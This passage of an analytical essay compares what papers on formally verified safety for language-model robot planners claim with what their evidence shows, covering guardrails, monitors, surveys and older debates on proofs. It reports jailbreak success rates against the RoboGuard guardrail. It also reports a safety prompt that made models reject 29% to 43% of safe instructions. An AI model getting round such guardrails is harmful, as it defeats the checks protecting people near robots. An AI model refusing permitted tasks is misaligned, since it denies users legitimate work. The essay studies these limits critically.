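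|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.183 | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| Without the translation into logic | 0.178 | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
| Without the language model's check | 0.072 | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |

The logic made almost no difference. Grigorev and colleagues acknowledge that "its overall impact is relatively limited", yet they conclude in the same passage that both parts are critical. The corrected plans were still missing about ten reference actions on average. The comparison appears to match actions by their text, so it may count a differently worded step as an error and make the plans look worse than they are.

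They also report nearly 40% fewer order errors than the best competing method. But in that comparison VerifyLLM ran on Claude, while the competing methods ran on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. With the same small model, VerifyLLM made 15.12 order errors against 16.80, a reduction of 10%.

SafePlan's subtitle begins "Leveraging Formal Logic", and the paper does contain logical rules. One rule, HarmTo(a, e) → Layer = F, forbids an action a if it would harm a person e. Similar rules cover the law, social values and an organisation's policies. Obi and colleagues turn the rules into a prompt, and the language model decides whether HarmTo is true and applies the rule. An action that no rule forbids is allowed by default, so a harmful action passes if the model fails to recognise the hazard.

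For instructions that pass, a language model writes conditions that must hold before, during and after each action. It uses these conditions to guide the robot's code, then checks the code against them up to three times. Obi and colleagues say openly that the method works "without requiring the full complexity of model checking".

They tested the screening stage on 621 instructions, of which 494 were unsafe. Across three language models, the number of unsafe instructions accepted fell from 1,094 to 104 out of 1,482, which is the 90.5% reduction reported in the abstract. The same prompt also made the models reject 29% to 43% of the safe instructions, all of which they had accepted without it. The abstract describes this result as "reasonable acceptance of safe tasks".

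The code-checking stage reached an average "success rate" of 95% with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 18 simulated tasks. This measure counts blocking faulty code as a success, so a system can score 100% without running any code, and both models did so on the six tasks about which objects were in the scene. Passing the check was also weak evidence that the code worked. On the six tasks about the robot's skills, all three programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash approved crashed.

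Some systems rely partly on a solver and partly on the language model following instructions. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which compiles a "safety contract" listing conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot. According to a November survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an SMT solver verifies these contracts. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. The planner also receives the contract as English instructions in its prompt, which the language model may or may not follow.

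### Plans that are "correct by construction"

LIMP, which builds a robot's plan from a formula, shows a different gap between wording and evidence. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) call its behaviour "correct-by-construction" in the abstract of *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*. The phrase refers to the plan's synthesis, in which the planner follows a path through the formula's automaton.

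The team tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. Although its planning method is correct by construction, 79% of its plans satisfied the instruction on the 39 instructions that combined descriptions of places with constraints on order or avoidance. Two planners that relied on a language model alone each reached 38%. On 37 instructions with complicated sequences, LIMP's rate was 65%. These figures do not include LIMP's review step, in which a user reads the interpreted task in English and can correct it.

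In one example, the user wants a green plush toy taken to a nearby whiteboard and warns the robot about another robot, which is standing in front of the toy. LIMP's formula for this instruction has the form

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))

A means that the robot is near the toy, B that it picks the toy up, C that it is near the whiteboard, D that it is near the other robot, and E that it puts the toy down. The formula requires ¬D only at the moment the robot is near the whiteboard, so a route there that passes close to the other robot satisfies it. LIMP's motion planner is stricter and treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle on the way to the whiteboard. The formula doesn't require ¬D while the robot drives to the toy, and the other robot is standing in front of the toy.

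Quartey and colleagues give the conditions later in the paper. A person has to confirm the formula, object detector errors are outside the paper's scope, and the surroundings must not change between mapping and execution. Quartey's 2026 dissertation includes the condition in its abstract, which describes robots "whose behavior can be assessed under the assumptions of their models".

### Where the conditions appear

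The table compares the wording of twelve papers with the evidence for it. Phrases in quotation marks are the authors' own.

| System or paper | Wording | Evidence | Main condition | Where the condition appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification and Refinement | Any combination of verified programs is safe | Model checking of each program, plus a theorem | The theorem's two assumptions | Theorem |
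| Zuzuárregui and Carpin | "formally verified" | Exhaustive search of a mission model | Language models write and approve the formula | System description |
| Quartey and colleagues | "correct-by-construction" | Plan built from the formula | The formula and the detected objects are right | Method and limitations |
| SafeTap | Correct however the environment changes | Shield built by synthesis | The slope changes slowly | List of formulas |
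| Safety Chip | "Enforcing Constraints" | Monitor that removes actions | Perfect truth values and transition model | Statement of the guarantee |
| SELP | "Safe and Efficient" plans | Constrained decoding | "Safe" means obeying the user's command | Definition of the safety rate |
| RoboGuard | "Safety Guardrails" | Automaton check of each plan | "Safe" is relative to formulas that a language model writes | Theorem |
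| *EvoPlan* | "Spatio-Temporal Guarantees" | Score on a predicted route, and a monitor | The rules concern measured quantities | Appendix |
| ConformalNL2LTL | Correct with a chosen probability | Calibration on 200 instructions | New instructions resemble the calibration set | Theorem |
| SENTINEL | All potential outcomes (early version) | Five sampled runs per task | No formal guarantee | Latest version |
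| Obi and colleagues | "Formal Logic" | A language model's judgement | The rules are part of a prompt | Method |
| Grigorev and colleagues | "Verification" | A language model's judgement | Spot checks only the syntax of formulas | Method |

All of these papers disclose the main condition on their guarantees, but usually outside the title and abstract. The same pattern appears outside robotics. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on AI agents that call software tools, is subtitled "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break". An appendix describes a central result, about which calls a safe gate can admit, as "relative to the models and to the view". The view is what the gate can observe. The result also covers one call at a time, while a contract has to hold for the rest of the execution.

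A claim can also be stronger in a paper's conclusion than in its abstract. Zuzuárregui and Carpin write in their abstract that the system meets "the specifications formulated by the user", and in their conclusion that it enables non-specialists to "be sure their requests are being satisfied appropriately". SPIN's search supports a version of the first statement. The second also requires the formula to match the request, and the only evidence for that is GPT-5's approval of sample traces.

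### What happens when other researchers repeat a claim

A restatement can be more careful than the original and still repeat its error. The revised abstract on joined programs extends the safety result to any combination of verified programs. Li and colleagues write that the proof holds "under stated assumptions", a condition that the abstract omits. But the theorem is false even under those assumptions, as the example of the raw meat and the salad shows. Readers of a survey can't notice the error unless someone has checked the proof.

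Some later papers, by contrast, credit the Safety Chip with more than its designers claimed. The designers had the functional safety standard IEC 61508 in mind but put compliance outside the scope of their paper. Quartey and colleagues credit it with "standard safety guarantees in robot task execution" and name the standard, although Stefanie Tellex is an author of both papers. Obi and colleagues give "collision avoidance" as an example of the rules it enforces, but its seven predicates record where the robot is and what it has switched on or picked up, and none describes a distance or a path. Li and colleagues describe it more accurately, as a monitor that removes actions that would violate its formulas.

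Two papers credit VerifyLLM with a formal method that it does not use. VerifyLLM prompts a language model to read a plan's proposed steps. In their review, Dantas and colleagues write that it "performs pre-execution LTL verification of robotic task plans" and classify it as based on temporal logic, although they have a separate category for checks by a language model. *ADF-EA* (2026), a paper on controlling the execution of AI agents' actions, groups VerifyLLM with the Safety Chip and SELP as systems that "constrain model-generated behavior using explicit specifications", but those two run proposed steps through an automaton.

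Surveys can also repeat numbers without their context. Li and colleagues repeat RoboGuard's headline figure of below 3% as the result under "worst-case jailbreaks", although that figure leaves out the two strongest attacks. Later in the survey, they report results from a newer benchmark, RoboJailBench, which used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview as the planner. In that benchmark, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of RoboPAIR from 81.11% to 31.11%, and an attack called conceptual deception still succeeded 94.44% of the time. The two evaluations used different planners and instructions, so the newer results do not refute the original one, but they show that the headline figure is a poor guide to RoboGuard's performance in another setting.

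Dantas and colleagues list the verifier tax, a finding by Sah and colleagues, as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In the original experiments, however, adding the verifier did not lower that share in any of the four settings. Li and colleagues repeat the finding as a warning that blocking unsafe actions can also block task completion. The original data give this version limited support, because completion fell clearly in only one setting.

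### The systematic review

The review by Dantas and colleagues is the broadest assessment of this kind of work. They followed PRISMA 2020, reporting rules for systematic reviews that come from medicine, and searched six databases in May 2026. They selected 38 studies on specifying, verifying or enforcing the safety of language-model agents. The studies cover software agents as well as robots, and 13 of them use temporal logic as their formal basis.

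Their abstract opens with the finding that "no system gives formally grounded, task-level safety guarantees" for the plans of such agents. "Task-level" means that the guarantee covers the whole task and not just single steps. They name five properties that a good method would need:

- soundness, which means that the method never approves a violation;
- completeness, which means that it covers all the relevant behaviour;
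- scalability to long plans;
- semantic grounding, which means that the formal rules mean what people intended;
- preservation of the agent's usefulness.

No study in the review has all five.

This conclusion is convincing because of semantic grounding. Several robot systems check whole plans against a formula, but none proves that the formula captures what people meant. The evidence does not support "no system" as a claim about the whole field, though. The 38 studies include VerifyLLM but not the Safety Chip, SELP, RoboGuard or the checker for robot programs, all of which use automata.

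Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, another method from medicine. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of these problems its evidence has: weak study design, conflicting results, narrow test conditions, and too little data. Seven claims ended at "very low", which means that better studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These include the claim that run-time enforcement with temporal logic achieves 100% compliance in closed domains. The two claims rated "moderate" are that no agent on a broad benchmark scored above 60% for safety and that language models write syntactically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Medical reviewers usually start observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues note that readers who prefer this rule should lower every rating by one level.

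These ratings apply to measured figures. A proof that an automaton rejects every plan that breaks its formula is no weaker when a compliance rate is rated "very low", and it does not make that rate more certain.

The review reports its own weaknesses in detail. One person did the original screening and did not keep the individual records. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and screened 37 records by title and abstract. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the repeated search found only 13 of the 38 studies. All three raters judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope, including the original reviewer, who had previously accepted them. They also found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed.

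### Proofs, models and the world

Philosophers and computer scientists debated the limits of such proofs long before language models. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a correctness proof relates two descriptions, a program and its specification. Both depend on a model of the world, and the proof cannot show that the model is right. He gave the example of an American early-warning radar in Greenland that mistook the rising moon for a missile attack in October 1960. Its designers had not considered the moon and the specification did not mention it, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have helped. The farm planner's row of beans that is too long for the field is a smaller case of the same problem.

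James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object that people can prove theorems about, from a program running on a physical machine. The machine's behaviour depends on causes, and only observation can support claims about it. Fetzer concluded that verification could never guarantee how a program would perform.

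Verification researchers replied angrily, some in a joint letter, that Fetzer was attacking a position they did not hold. They had always understood proofs as relative to a model of the programming language and the machine. A second reply is that verification still removes errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), a University of Utah team tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated code and found errors in every one. CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, had errors only in its unproved parts, so the proof had eliminated a whole class of errors. One of the remaining errors was where Smith and Fetzer would have expected it, in the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

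A processor is easier to model than a robot's surroundings because engineers build it to match a written description. The predicates in a robot's vocabulary have to describe places, such as kitchens, that weren't built to match them.

The argument resumed in 2024 with proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe systems with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate shows that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, so the guarantee is conditional by definition. They also accept bounds on the probability of harm instead of absolute proofs, and world models that include uncertainty about how the world behaves.

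Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that most of the threats people worry about are too complex to model accurately enough for a strong proof. He also argued that nobody can measure physical starting conditions precisely enough, and that a proof about a physical system requires continued inspection of that system. A proof about software can be copied and rechecked anywhere.

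The disagreement is partly about whether a model can be broad enough to include what really happens and still narrow enough to prove something useful. The shield for a galloping robot has the same trade-off, because the assumption that makes galloping possible also excludes the embankment. For narrow tasks, such as keeping a slow robot inside a fenced area, a broad model may let the robot work. For a robot that follows any instruction in any home, Dickson's objection is much harder to answer.

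### Is it enough to state the conditions?

Authors can fairly reply that stating conditions in the body of a paper is normal scientific practice. Mathematicians put assumptions in the theorem, and in formal methods "verified" always means verified against a specification. Quartey makes this defence well. He uses "verifiable" to mean that explicit specifications and representations let people check aspects of a robot's behaviour, not that every aspect has passed a check. Formal reasoning establishes properties within a model, while experiments test how well the model matches the environment, and he writes that "These forms of evidence support different claims".

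This defence works for readers trained in formal methods who read the whole paper. It works less well for farmers, the intended users of Zuzuárregui and Carpin's planner, who are unlikely to know that "formally verified" means verified against a particular formula. Specialists also lose track of conditions, as the descriptions of the Safety Chip and VerifyLLM show.

A precise claim would fit in an abstract. It would name the vocabulary, the model, the formula and the evidence. For the farm planner, it could read as follows:

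For each mission the planner accepts, SPIN has searched every run of a model converted from the mission file and found none that breaks the mission's formula. The formula describes the order of the robot's five to nine kinds of action and the sensor readings that decide between them. The check does not cover the field's boundary or the robot's motion. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the formula from the user's request, and GPT-5 approved it after reading sample traces. In 63 of 70 attempts at 14 missions, the planner produced a verified mission that matched what the user wanted. The researchers ran the missions in simulation.
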